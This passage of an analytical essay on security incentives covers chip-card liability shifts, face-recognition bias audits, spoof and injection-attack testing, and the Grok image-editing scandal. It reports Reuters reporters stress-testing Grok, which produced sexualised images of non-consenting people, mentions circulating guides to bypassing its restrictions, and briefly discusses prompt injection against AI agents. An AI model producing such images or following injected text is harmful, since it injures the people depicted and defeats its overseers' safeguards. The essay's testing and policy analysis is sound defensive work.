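A message authentication code (MAC) is a function whose result nobody can feasibly work out without the key. The bank does the same calculation as the card and refuses the purchase if the codes differ. A thief who records the whole exchange learns only that purchase's code, which won't work for the next one because the counter and the random number will have changed.

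The system around the code had weaknesses. *Chip and PIN is Broken* (2010), by Steven Murdoch, Saar Drimer, Ross Anderson and Mike Bond, showed that a small device between a stolen card and the terminal could signal to the terminal that the PIN was correct and to the card that the customer was signing instead. A French gang did this with a second chip hidden inside stolen cards and spent several hundred thousand euros before being arrested. Banks could fix the flaw by checking transaction records for the contradiction. The attack did not reveal any keys or let anyone make a working copy of a chip.

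### Moving the loss

Many countries had adopted chip cards years before the United States. American banks usually paid for counterfeit purchases in shops, while the shops would have had to buy the new terminals. Neither had much reason to move first, because chip cards and chip terminals were of little use without each other.

Visa announced its plan for the change in 2011. From 1 October 2015, if someone used a counterfeit of a chip card at a terminal that could read only stripes, the shop would bear the loss. If the card had no chip but the terminal could read one, the bank that issued the card would pay. If both or neither had the technology, the bank would pay as before. In the break-even model, a shop's share of the harm in the first case rose from roughly zero to one. *Americans have had chip cards for a year* (2016) reports that many merchants had been reluctant to spend around $1,000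 on a new terminal and that the deadline nudged them to buy one. A shop that expected $200 of counterfeit purchases a year would recover the cost in five years.

Adoption was quick but well behind the deadline. About 392,000 American merchant locations accepted chips in September 2015. A year later 36% of storefronts did, according to Visa (2016), and by June 2019 the figure was 80%, or more than 3.7 million locations. Some shops had bought terminals but were still waiting for the payment industry to certify them. Milam's Market, a small Florida grocery chain, sued the card networks in 2016 because it was paying for counterfeit purchases while it waited. Within months the networks had simplified certification and limited the charges that banks could pass on. The Orange Book's certification queue had been longer, but delays there did not leave anyone with a monthly bill.

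Some banks and shops would have moved to chips without the liability rule, because the Target theft had embarrassed the industry and, in October 2014, President Obama ordered chips in the government's own payment cards. Petrol stations offer a rough comparison, because the card networks gave their pumps a later deadline and then postponed it until April 2021. Criminals continued to favour pumps for copying magnetic stripes and using the copies long after most large shops had switched to chips.

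### What happened to fraud

Counterfeit fraud fell fast where chips were in use. Mastercard's figures, reported by PYMNTS (2016), show that its cost fell 54% between April 2015 and April 2016 at retailers that had finished or nearly finished switching to chips. Visa (2018) reported a drop since September 2015 of 80% for upgraded merchants and 48% for all American merchants. By March 2019, the drops had reached 87% and 62% (Visa, 2019).

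Visa had promoted the change and chose these numbers, and the figure for upgraded merchants flatters the chip because criminals could take their counterfeits to shops that had not upgraded. The two numbers together give an idea of how much this happened. Let w be the share of the 2015 losses that fell on merchants who had upgraded by March 2019, and g the growth in losses at all the others:

−0.62 = −0.87w + (1 − w)g

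If upgraded merchants had accounted for more than about 71% of the losses, losses at the remaining merchants must have risen. At a share of 80%, they would have risen by 38%. Visa did not publish the share, so a rise is only a plausible reading. The overall fall of 62% is still large, and it already includes any losses that moved between shops.

It does not include fraud that moved out of shops. Online shops ask for the card number, the expiry date and the printed code, and the chip plays no part. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) estimated that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud, mostly online, rose by more, from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Online shopping was growing anyway, so the chip can't account for all of the increase, but Britain had seen a similar pattern after it moved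 to chips in the mid-2000s. British losses on purchases made without the card present more than doubled between 2004 and 2008, from about £150 million to about £330 million. Counterfeit losses fell at first and then rose above their old level, as criminals copied the stripes of British cards and used them in countries that still accepted stripes, including the United States.

Online shops usually bear the loss on such purchases, so part of what the banks saved became a cost to other businesses. A shop can often pass the loss back by sending the customer through the bank's identity check, but many American shops would rather accept some fraud than lose customers at an extra step. A secret key protects purchases at the shop counter, but online these shops and the banks rely heavily on machine-learning models that score each purchase by details such as the amount, the device and the delivery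 address. The models often have to tell good customers from thieves who imitate them, and thieves test stolen numbers with tiny purchases to see what gets through.

### A waiver and a bill

An official who waived an Orange Book requirement got a cheaper and newer computer straight away. If a spy later exploited the gap, the theft might stay secret for years, and nobody would trace it to that tender. A shop that put off buying a chip terminal lost money from its account on each counterfeit purchase, so it had a reason to upgrade even if it didn't understand the chip or believe in it. The card networks could still grant exceptions to a whole industry, as they did for petrol stations, but a single shop could not exempt itself.

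The two programmes also differed in what could be measured. The evaluation centre could count certificates, which recorded that a design had certain properties when the evaluation ended. It had no count of stolen secrets, so it could not find out whether B2 systems prevented more thefts than C2 systems. Card networks had a record of every disputed purchase, including whether the terminal and the card had chips. They could use these records to decide easily who should pay and to see that the safeguard was working.

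### What machine learning lacks

A liability shift for AI products would need a defence comparable to the chip. The card rule assigns losses according to whether a party had the equipment, which is fair because a thief without the key cannot produce the code. Nobody has a comparable defence for a model that reads text or recognises faces, and adaptive attacks beat most of the published defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. If a law moved losses away from firms that had installed an approved filter, those firms would stop paying for attacks that got past it and would have little reason to improve it. For models, it makes more sense to charge the firm for the loss, whatever safeguards it had. That requires records good enough to show that an attack caused the loss, which payment networks had before they had chips.

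Testing alone can't show that a system is secure. The Orange Book called for proofs because a system that survives a team of hired attackers may only have faced an unimaginative team. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) accepted that testing adds to an evaluator's confidence but rejected it as the sole basis for a rating. The problem is worse for a chatbot, which accepts any text. Nobody can prove that a chatbot won't give harmful advice either, because a proof needs an exact rule to check and nobody has one for harmful advice.

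The old rules may be more useful around the model than inside it. An AI agent misled by a prompt injection is much like the tampered text editor. The rule David C recommends limits such an agent according to who wrote the text it reads. The rule against copying secrets into unclassified files would instead limit it according to what it has already read, so ordinary software would block it from sending anything to outsiders once it had opened a private file. This would also work against future injections, with the same exceptions for hidden leaks, but it would probably annoy users as much as ADEPT-50 did.

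Timing will matter even more than it did in the 1980s. Digital's kernel was out of date after eight years of development, and a developer would probably replace an AI model before even a one-year certification was finished. For ordinary commercial systems, the National Research Council suggested that independent experts review the design early, that the product go on sale without waiting for a full examination, and that reports of real incidents then show what needs fixing. Early customers would take more risk, but evaluators would learn from actual attackers and could see from incidents across the whole market when criminals had moved to another product.

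## Face recognition: published audits and tests against spoofing

Face-recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and reports a match if they are similar enough to the numbers for another photograph. People use it to unlock phones and open bank accounts, and police forces use it to search collections of mugshots. Because a face is public, unlike the secret key in a payment chip, a face check depends on a model's judgement of a picture. That judgement was much less reliable for some groups of people than for others, and it could mistake a photograph or a mask for a live person. Academics pressed companies to improve reliability by publishing scores under the companies' names. The pressure to prevent spoofing came mostly from identity rules and buyers that called for a test.

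### The Gender Shades audit

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software that labels a face male or female, a simpler task than recognition. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold such software as an online service for app developers, and none of them reported its accuracy on existing tests in their documentation. Gebru worked at Microsoft at the time.

The existing tests would have revealed little about performance on darker-skinned women. In one that the US government released in 2015, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were women with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru collected the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries that had many women in parliament and were at opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist placed each face on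 a six-step scale of skin types, and the researchers counted the three palest steps as lighter and the rest as darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the new benchmark.

In April and May 2017 the three services mislabelled between 6% and 12% of all the faces. Their error rates for lighter-skinned men were 0.8% or less. For darker-skinned women the rates were 20.8% at Microsoft, 34.5% at Face++ and 34.7% at IBM, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

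The African portraits were generally of lower quality than the European ones, which could have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this on the South African portraits alone, which were sharp and evenly lit and showed members with a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's service labelled every man and every lighter-skinned woman in them correctly but mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the models' training data had too few examples of the face shapes, hairstyles or make-up that go with darker skin, so skin colour may not be the direct cause.

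### Why this is a robustness failure

People usually discuss these results as a matter of fairness, but they are also a case of distribution shift in the mix of faces. The companies did not disclose their training data, so this explanation is a well-supported inference. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) describes a 2011 study in which Western algorithms did better on Caucasian faces and East Asian algorithms on East Asian faces. It also reports that Microsoft fixed most of its problem by balancing its data.

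An average over the wrong mix of people hides this kind of failure. IBM's service was wrong on 12.1% of the parliamentarians. If its error rate for each group stayed the same and the mix of people matched the government's 2015 test, the total would be:

0.044 × 34.7% + 0.160 × 12.0% + 0.202 × 7.1% + 0.594 × 0.3% ≈ 5.1%

The terms are darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. A developer who relied on that test would have thought the product more than twice as accurate as a developer who tested it on the parliamentarians would have, and would have had little reason to look for the group it was failing.

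### The retest

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their paper to the three companies in December 2017, with the company names removed, and made it public with the names in February 2018. In August 2018, Buolamwini and Raji ran the same faces through the same services again, and they reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested two more companies, Amazon and a small face-recognition firm called Kairos.

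| Company | Named in the first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, August 2018 | Error on everyone, 2017 | Same, August 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |

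All three named companies released new versions within seven months, and accuracy improved most for the group on which they had done worst. No group lost accuracy overall, so the fix was much easier to justify inside a company than adversarial training.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos works as a natural experiment. The companies that the audit had publicly embarrassed ended up far ahead on average, while Amazon and Kairos scored about as badly on darker-skinned women as those companies had a year earlier. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates, which is unusually direct evidence that the audit prompted them.

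This is still a weak experiment. Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they might have been improving as fast as the other three companies from a worse start. The sample is only five companies, and the researchers did not add Amazon and Kairos at random. They chose Amazon because it was selling face recognition to the police, and Kairos because its chief executive had responded publicly to the first audit. Kairos had therefore felt some of the pressure, and Amazon's staff could have read about the audit in the news. If either company had started to react, the table understates the audit's effect.

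The retest also used the original faces, and Buolamwini was an author of both papers. She and Raji had not given the benchmark to anyone, but the portraits were on parliamentary websites and the first paper explained how to rebuild the set, so a company could have tuned its service to it. IBM built its own version and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with the 17.0% that Buolamwini and Raji measured. IBM's figure was lower because it counted only answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence. Neither audit counted faces that a service failed to detect, which makes a service look more accurate if it fails to detect the difficult ones.

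These problems make the size of the effect uncertain, but the audit very probably caused part of the improvement. However, IBM responded partly by building a more varied collection of faces from photographs that people had posted on Flickr, and none of those people had agreed to be in a face-recognition dataset.

### NIST's continuing tests

Labelling a face male or female is a different task from deciding whose face it is, and a company can fix one and neglect the other. NIST has tested face recognition for many years. Companies submit their algorithms voluntarily, and NIST runs them on large collections of official photographs that it does not release. This makes it much harder to tune a product to the test than it was with the photographs of parliamentarians.

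NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) compared the performance of 189 algorithms across demographic groups. When given photographs of two different people, the software wrongly declared a match 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. False matches are more dangerous than missed ones because they can lead police to the wrong person or let a stranger into an account. A missed match usually means that somebody has to try again.

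Missed matches and false matches have different causes. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, updated in March 2025, missed matches depend heavily on the photograph. A camera that underexposes dark skin will cause them. False matches occur even between excellent photographs, and one possible reason is that the training data contained too few people from the affected group.

Face recognition has become much more accurate since 2019, but gaps between groups remain. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the best algorithm's rate of missed matches fell by two-thirds between 2020 and 2025, to 0.13%, at a setting that allows about one false match in 33,000 comparisons. Among the ten best algorithms, false matches were on average 23 times as common for people born in West Africa as for people born in Eastern Europe, and 4.6 times as common for women as for men. Some of this may be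 an artefact of the data, because country of birth is a crude stand-in for race and a visa photograph filed under the wrong name shows up as a false match. Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a face-recognition company, told the federation that the difference between racial groups in practice is closer to 1.5 times.

Eight of the leading companies had submitted at least four versions of their software, so the Federation of American Scientists could see how the gaps by region of birth, sex and age changed. Toshiba, Idemia and ROC narrowed theirs, SenseTime's grew, and the other four had mixed results. All eight knew that NIST would publish their scores, so publication evidently doesn't force a company to close the gaps, but it does help a company that wants to. Klare said his company had learned of differences from NIST's figures and then worked to reduce them.

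### Leaving the police market

Some of the companies under the most pressure withdrew or restricted their face-recognition products. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM left the business, Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police departments until Congress passed a law regulating the technology. According to *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), many organisations cited Gender Shades when they adopted such moratoria.

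Microsoft had the best results of the five products in the 2018 retest, so by that measure it was withdrawing a product it had already fixed. In 2022 it also announced that it would retire gender labelling, the feature that the audit had led it to fix. Objections had shifted from whether the software worked on everyone to whether anyone should use it, which greater accuracy doesn't resolve.

Police forces went on using face recognition from other suppliers. The Federation of American Scientists names Clearview, a specialist with no consumer brand to protect, as one of the most widely used in American law enforcement. By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after a false match, most of them of Black people. In one, police jailed Christopher Gatlin for 17 months based on a match with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, with no corroborating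 evidence. No algorithm could be expected to identify anyone reliably from that picture. A rule about how police use a match might have prevented this, but pressure on developers couldn't have. The Federal Trade Commission has already acted against one user of face recognition. It barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using the technology in its shops for five years, after staff followed and searched customers whom the system had wrongly flagged as shoplifters.

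### Testing for photographs and masks

An impostor can try to pass a face check by holding up a photograph, playing a video on a screen or wearing a mask. The industry calls these presentation attacks. The defence is a second model that checks whether a live person is in front of the camera. In the active version, the user has to blink or turn their head, while the passive version uses only the picture.

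The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes how to test a detector of fake faces. A laboratory makes several kinds of fake, presents each kind to the product many times and counts how often the product accepts it. It reports the results for each kind separately, because an average could conceal that a product stops every photograph but misses half the masks. The laboratory also measures how often the product rejects real people, since a product could stop every fake by rejecting everybody.

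The standard covers how to test and report, but whoever relies on the result sets the pass mark. Commercial laboratories such as iBeta in the United States test products at several levels of difficulty, and vendors advertise the level they have passed. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes passwordless login, runs its own certification scheme for biometric products.

### Who asks for the test

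NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) contain the most specific rule, which applies to companies that verify people's identities online for US federal agencies. When such a company collects a face image remotely, it must use a spoof detector that lets through fewer than 7% of impostors using fakes. The tests must follow ISO/IEC 30107-3, and independent bodies must repeat them periodically. This is much firmer than the EU AI Act's general duty of robustness because it sets a figure that products must meet.

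A limit of 7% is still fairly generous. An attacker with ten independent tries at a product that barely passes would have a 52% chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.93¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, since a mask that fails once will probably fail again. But the limit protects much better when the service also locks people out after a few failures.

The guidelines also limit the gaps between groups that Gender Shades made famous. No group by sex, age or skin tone may have an error rate more than 25% above the whole population's. In NIST's top ten algorithms, false matches are on average 4.6 times as common for women as for men. If half of a service's users are women, an algorithm with that gap would fail, since the rate for women would be 64% above the overall rate. Because the limit is relative, a company can't meet it by reducing errors by the same proportion for every group.

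Bank rules tend to be vaguer. The European Banking Authority's 2022 guidelines on opening accounts remotely call for a liveness check when no employee is supervising, and India's central bank requires spoof detection when banks identify customers by video. Neither sets a maximum error rate, so each bank has to decide what to ask for in a tender. The obvious choice is a certificate under the ISO standard.

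### What happens in a dark room

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs its own tests of these products with volunteers. In the 2024 tests, Idemia's detector caught every spoof, but *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*, an article on the trade news site Biometric Update, reports that products in general still turned away too many real users.

Poor lighting makes spoofing detectors reject many more real people. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, photographed 634 volunteers with three models of smartphone and ran the pictures through nine commercial passive spoofing detectors. The vendors had set their products to reject 1% of real people, and DHS treats 3% as acceptable. Judged on the phone where each did worst, seven of the nine stayed below 3% in a well-lit office with staff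 helping. Four stayed below it when volunteers took their own selfies with an automatic app, and only one did in near darkness. One product that rejected nobody in the office rejected 66% of people in near darkness on an iPhone.

All but one of these products were already in commercial use. Howard and colleagues did not present any fakes, so their results don't show whether the detectors also miss more attacks in bad light. They do show that the detectors reject more real users in bad light. A vendor may be tempted to reduce those rejections by making the detector more lenient, which would let more fakes through everywhere. Automatic brakes that worked by day and failed at night had a similar problem, and the remedy is also to test products in the conditions where people will use them. A certificate earned in good lighting reveals little about how well a detector will work for a customer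 in a dim bedroom. NIST's guidelines require companies to assess their biometrics in conditions like those in which people will use them.

Eighteen products took part in a further round of DHS tests in 2025, and their results varied widely. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that the product with the best security score let no attacks through. Paravision (2026), an American vendor, announced that its product was the only one of the twelve passive detectors to meet all of DHS's thresholds. DHS identifies products by code in these results, and the vendors that come forward are the winners. Buyers therefore don't learn which vendors did badly, and a weak vendor avoids the embarrassment that pushed IBM and Microsoft to act. The codes also make it hard for outsiders to check whether a vendor's product has improved from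 one year to the next.

### Injected video

A product can pass every test under ISO/IEC 30107-3 and still accept a deepfake, because the standard covers attacks that present an object to the camera. In an injection attack, the attacker instead feeds a false video into the software as if it came from the camera. The detector may still flag the video, but it was built to detect paper, screens and masks, and a good deepfake shows none of the signs they leave.

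Injection also makes fraud easier to repeat, because an attacker who has found a way to inject one video can do it thousands of times, whereas somebody has to hold up each photograph or wear each mask. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency and the European Association for Biometrics were already examining the problem in 2021. The European standards body CEN published a test method, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, in 2024. ISO is using it as the starting point for an international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, which was still a working draft in mid-2026 and is due for publication in 2027.

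The European method grades attacks by how much time, expertise and access they require. A product tested at one level also has to withstand the attacks at lower levels. In *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a Biometric Update post sponsored by iBeta, the laboratory's assistant director David Yambay explains that any part of a product may stop an attack, so an ordinary software check that detects a fake camera counts as much as a model that recognises a deepfake.

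NIST's 2025 guidelines require identity companies to look for signs of fake cameras and to analyse submitted images for forgery. The companies must record how many known forgeries their software misses and, if asked, tell the agencies that rely on them. NIST limits how many masks and photographs the software may miss but sets no such limit for forgeries. It says that spoof detection and live capture cannot stop every attack that uses fake cameras or forged images.

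The closest equivalent to a payment chip would be a camera that signs its video with a secret key, which would prove that it came from a real device. NIST recommends something similar but doesn't require it. Specialists at the European Association for Biometrics consider signed video feasible but unlikely to become mandatory soon, because many ordinary phones and webcams lack the protection. A signed video would still need a spoof check, because anyone can point a genuine camera at a screen.

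### A market with a number in it

Spoof detection is probably the clearest example of customers paying for a model because it resists attack. A bank that opens an account for an impostor may lose its own money, so the buyer bears more of the harm than with most AI products. Attacks also seem to be common. Biometric Update, which sells a market report on the subject, forecasts more than 301 million injection attempts in 2028 among over 4 billion checks, or about one in 13. Under the break-even formula of Raff and colleagues, a firm with a model that is 95% accurate should accept a loss of up to 7 points of accuracy at that rate, even if a successful attack costs no more than an ordinary mistake. Biometric Update has an interest in a high forecast, but a tenth of that rate would still justify giving up 0.7 points.

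Antivirus software is a comparable case, since it has had paying customers and independent testers for decades and faces attackers every day. But its testers mostly use malware that is already in circulation, whereas a spoofing laboratory makes its own fakes and tries to get them past the product. The laboratory's method is closer to the adaptive attacks that researchers recommend for testing, although a laboratory working through fixed levels is more predictable than a criminal.

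A buyer can require spoof resistance in a contract because the test has a definite answer. A live person either was in front of the camera or was not, and a laboratory can count the mistakes without seeing the vendor's code. No such test exists for harmful answers from a chatbot, and the sentences people can type vary far more than the fakes they can hold up to a camera.

Demand for injection tests followed the publication of a test method rather than the appearance of the threat. Specialists were studying injection in 2021, but iBeta began selling tests for it only in 2026, after Europe had published a method. Yambay says that customers were asking for the tests and that a coming European deadline is forcing many vendors to act. Deepfakes also got better and cheaper over those years, so the standard doesn't explain all of the demand. But a vendor that could stop injected video in 2022 would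 have had no accepted way to prove it to a bank.

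## Grok's image editing: public outcry, a partial fix and a new prohibition

A bank that buys a weak spoofing detector loses its own money, but most of the people harmed by Grok's image editing were not its customers, so they had no subscription to cancel. Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and has a public account on Musk's social network X. In late December 2025, users could ask that account to alter a photograph someone else had posted, and it replied publicly with the new picture. Many users asked it to undress people.

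### From the first images to the first restrictions

AI Forensics, a European research group, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that 53% contained people in minimal clothing. Of these, 81% appeared to be women and 2% appeared to be 18 or younger. Google's Gemini model estimated the ages, so the 2% figure is rough.

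Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated this figure from a sample. It counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, so some of the images may not meet a legal definition of abuse material.

On 5 January 2026 Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, asked X to explain by 9 January how it was protecting British users. On 9 January X limited image generation through the public account to paying subscribers. The British government objected that this made creating unlawful images a premium service. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever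 is greater. In the worst cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block the site. Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok.

On 14 January X announced that the public account would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also promised to block such images in places where they were illegal. The Philippines blocked Grok a day or two later, but both it and Malaysia had lifted their blocks by early February.

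Outside pressure almost certainly caused these changes. X acted on the day Ofcom's deadline expired and again two days after the investigation began, and no new model came out that week to explain them. It's much harder to tell which pressure mattered most, because the press, several governments and Ofcom all acted within about ten days.

### The Reuters tests

Outsiders can judge a model's robustness only against its intended behaviour, and it is doubtful that xAI intended Grok to refuse these requests before January. The company had advertised a "spicy mode" for its image and video generator. Vergnolle argues that the company removed its guardrails or never built them, and cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users. After the announcement of 14 January, outsiders had a stated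 intention to test Grok against.

On 3 February Reuters published *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*, which NDTV carried in full as *Grok Creates Sexualised Images Even When Told Subjects Don't Consent*. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, to the Grok chatbot, which replies privately. They asked it to show the subjects in sexually provocative or humiliating poses and told it that the subjects had not agreed.

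Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts from Reuters reporters (82%). In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned it that the subject was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had told it that the pictures would be used to degrade the person. In a second batch on 27 and 28 January, it complied with 29 of 43 (67%). Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything between the two batches. If nothing had changed, a drop at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten, so it is weak evidence of improvement.

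When Grok didn't comply, it seldom refused outright, and it described a request as inappropriate only seven times. Some attempts ended in silence or a generic error message, and others produced pictures of different, apparently invented people. An error message protects the subject that time, but the next try might succeed.

The reporters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every one. The technology available in January 2026 could therefore easily refuse these requests. The prompts were about the easiest test a safeguard can face, because they were undisguised and spelled out the lack of consent. Grok failed this test without any adaptive attack, but the other models' refusals don't show that they were robust to harder ones.

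Reuters also found that the public account was no longer producing as many sexualised pictures. Nobody seems to have repeated the AI Forensics count, so the size of that improvement is unknown. The private chatbot, whose results the public could not see, still produced such images.

### Paywalls, blocks and refusals

X and xAI used several measures in January, which protect people to very different degrees.

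| Measure | Effect | What remains possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charging for the feature | Fewer people can use it, and those who do leave payment details | Subscribers get the same pictures |
| Restricting the public account | The pictures stop appearing as replies on X | The same request in the private chatbot |
| Blocking by location | Users in certain countries cannot make the pictures | Users elsewhere can still alter photographs of people in those countries |
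| Refusing reliably | The request fails for every user, in every version of the product | Whatever attacks the developer has not anticipated |

Only reliable refusal makes the product more robust, whether it comes from training the model or from a filter that checks each picture before delivery. The other measures still let some users produce the picture. Blocking by location has a particular weakness, because the person in the photograph can be harmed wherever the user is. Users can also use a VPN to appear to be in another country.

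The evidence since January suggests that xAI relied heavily on such blocks. In its October update, Ofcom reported that the company, now called SpaceXAI, had stopped people with British internet addresses from making, viewing or sharing pornographic images with the stand-alone chatbot. Ofcom also wrote that the company had blocked people from using that chatbot to make images of real people in revealing clothing around the time Ofcom's investigation opened in January. This appears to conflict with the Reuters results from late January. The restriction may have arrived after the second batch of tests, covered only some countries or not worked well. Reuters did not publish separate figures for its British reporters, so its tests can't show which explanation is right.

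In June an investigation by *Wired* found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), a French account of the investigation, adds that guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating openly. Pictures that stay online are better evidence of how well a company removes content than of what its model will still produce. The guides are more worrying because they meant that determined users could get round the restrictions without being experts.

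### Why Ofcom could investigate X but not the chatbot

The worst results in the Reuters tests came from the part of the product that British law barely covers. The Online Safety Act regulates services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that a chatbot falls outside the act if people can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. Even if a chatbot is covered, a picture it makes without searching the internet falls under the act only if the picture is pornographic or users can share it with each other through the service. For pornographic pictures, the provider must check users' ages.

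Ofcom could therefore investigate how X handled the images on its network, but not how the stand-alone chatbot created illegal ones. The same gap produces odd results elsewhere. Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) mentions that Ofcom fined an AI nudification site, which removes the clothes from people in photographs, for lacking proper age checks. The site could have let adults make such images of strangers without breaking that rule.

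A separate British law made it a crime from 6 February for users to create an intimate image of someone without consent, or to ask for one. This may deter some people, but it does not require the developer to make the product refuse such requests.

Ofcom still obtained changes that it could not have ordered. In its October update, it attributes the restrictions on the stand-alone chatbot to its "engagement" with the company. During the investigation, Ofcom also found that some accounts without age checks could reach pornography on X, and X closed the gap. Ofcom, which had an open case against one Musk company, evidently had some influence over another. But informal influence produces no published requirement that anyone can test the product against later.

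By October Ofcom had finished gathering evidence but had not issued even a provisional decision. The European Commission, which opened its own investigation on 26 January, had not reached a decision by early December, when Vergnolle was still urging it to secure "meaningful consequences". Ireland's data protection authority also has an inquiry open. The January restrictions came within days, but the formal rulings are still pending after more than ten months.

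American cases are at an earlier stage. On 23 November two Democratic state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports their claim that the companies harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards when they designed and launched Grok. No court has tested that claim yet. Clubic reports that SpaceX, the Musk company that absorbed xAI, has already put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its stock-market listing papers. In the break-even model, these legal risks raise what a failure costs the firm, even though most of the harm falls on strangers.

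### What the EU prohibited

The European Union responded to this kind of tool with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added two entries to Article 5 of the AI Act, the list of practices that are illegal whatever safeguards a firm offers. Both have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material.

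Eleven months from outcry to ban is fast compared with automatic braking, where a rule that Congress ordered in 2021 still doesn't bind any carmaker. The EU had an advantage because legislators could add the ban to a bill already under way, which was mainly meant to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

Unlike the rest of Article 5, the new entries make safeguards part of the legal test. If a system's purpose is to produce such material, its provider may not put it on the EU market. A general image tool is illegal only if its design makes such output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and if it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" that outcome and to correct misuse that people observe or report. The law firm William Fry notes in *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) that the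 ability to make such images is not enough to break the law, and thinks a provider would struggle to defend itself by pointing to its terms of use.

The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go to court.

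The ban also covers less than the public objected to. The regulation's explanatory recitals exclude realistic, partly nude pictures in which intimate parts stay covered. Reuters did not ask Grok for nudity or explicit sexual acts, so the new rule would probably have allowed all 74 pictures that Grok made for Reuters. It would probably also have allowed many of the pictures of people in minimal clothing that AI Forensics counted. A woman whose colleagues share a fake picture of her in a bikini will have to rely on other laws.

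### "Reliably prevent" as a demand for robustness

Few laws have come this close to requiring a general-purpose product to withstand deliberate attack. Under Recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. The provider must account for known and foreseeable misuse, including foreseeable ways to bypass the safeguards without significant technical modification.

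A jailbreak is that kind of circumvention, because a cleverly worded prompt does not modify the system. A provider that tested only blunt requests, like those Reuters used, would have a weak case. Guides like those for Grok make a method "known", so a provider should at least test against the methods they describe. Foreseeable attacks also include unpublished ones, so in practice a provider needs testers who adapt their attacks to the safeguards. Unlike an Orange Book evaluation, the duty to correct misuse continues after release.

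The "state of the art" standard judges each firm against its best competitors. If the ban had covered the Reuters prompts, the refusal of all of them by three chatbots would have been strong evidence against Grok. The comparison provides much less evidence when every firm has the same weakness. A company also gains little under this rule by getting far ahead of the others.

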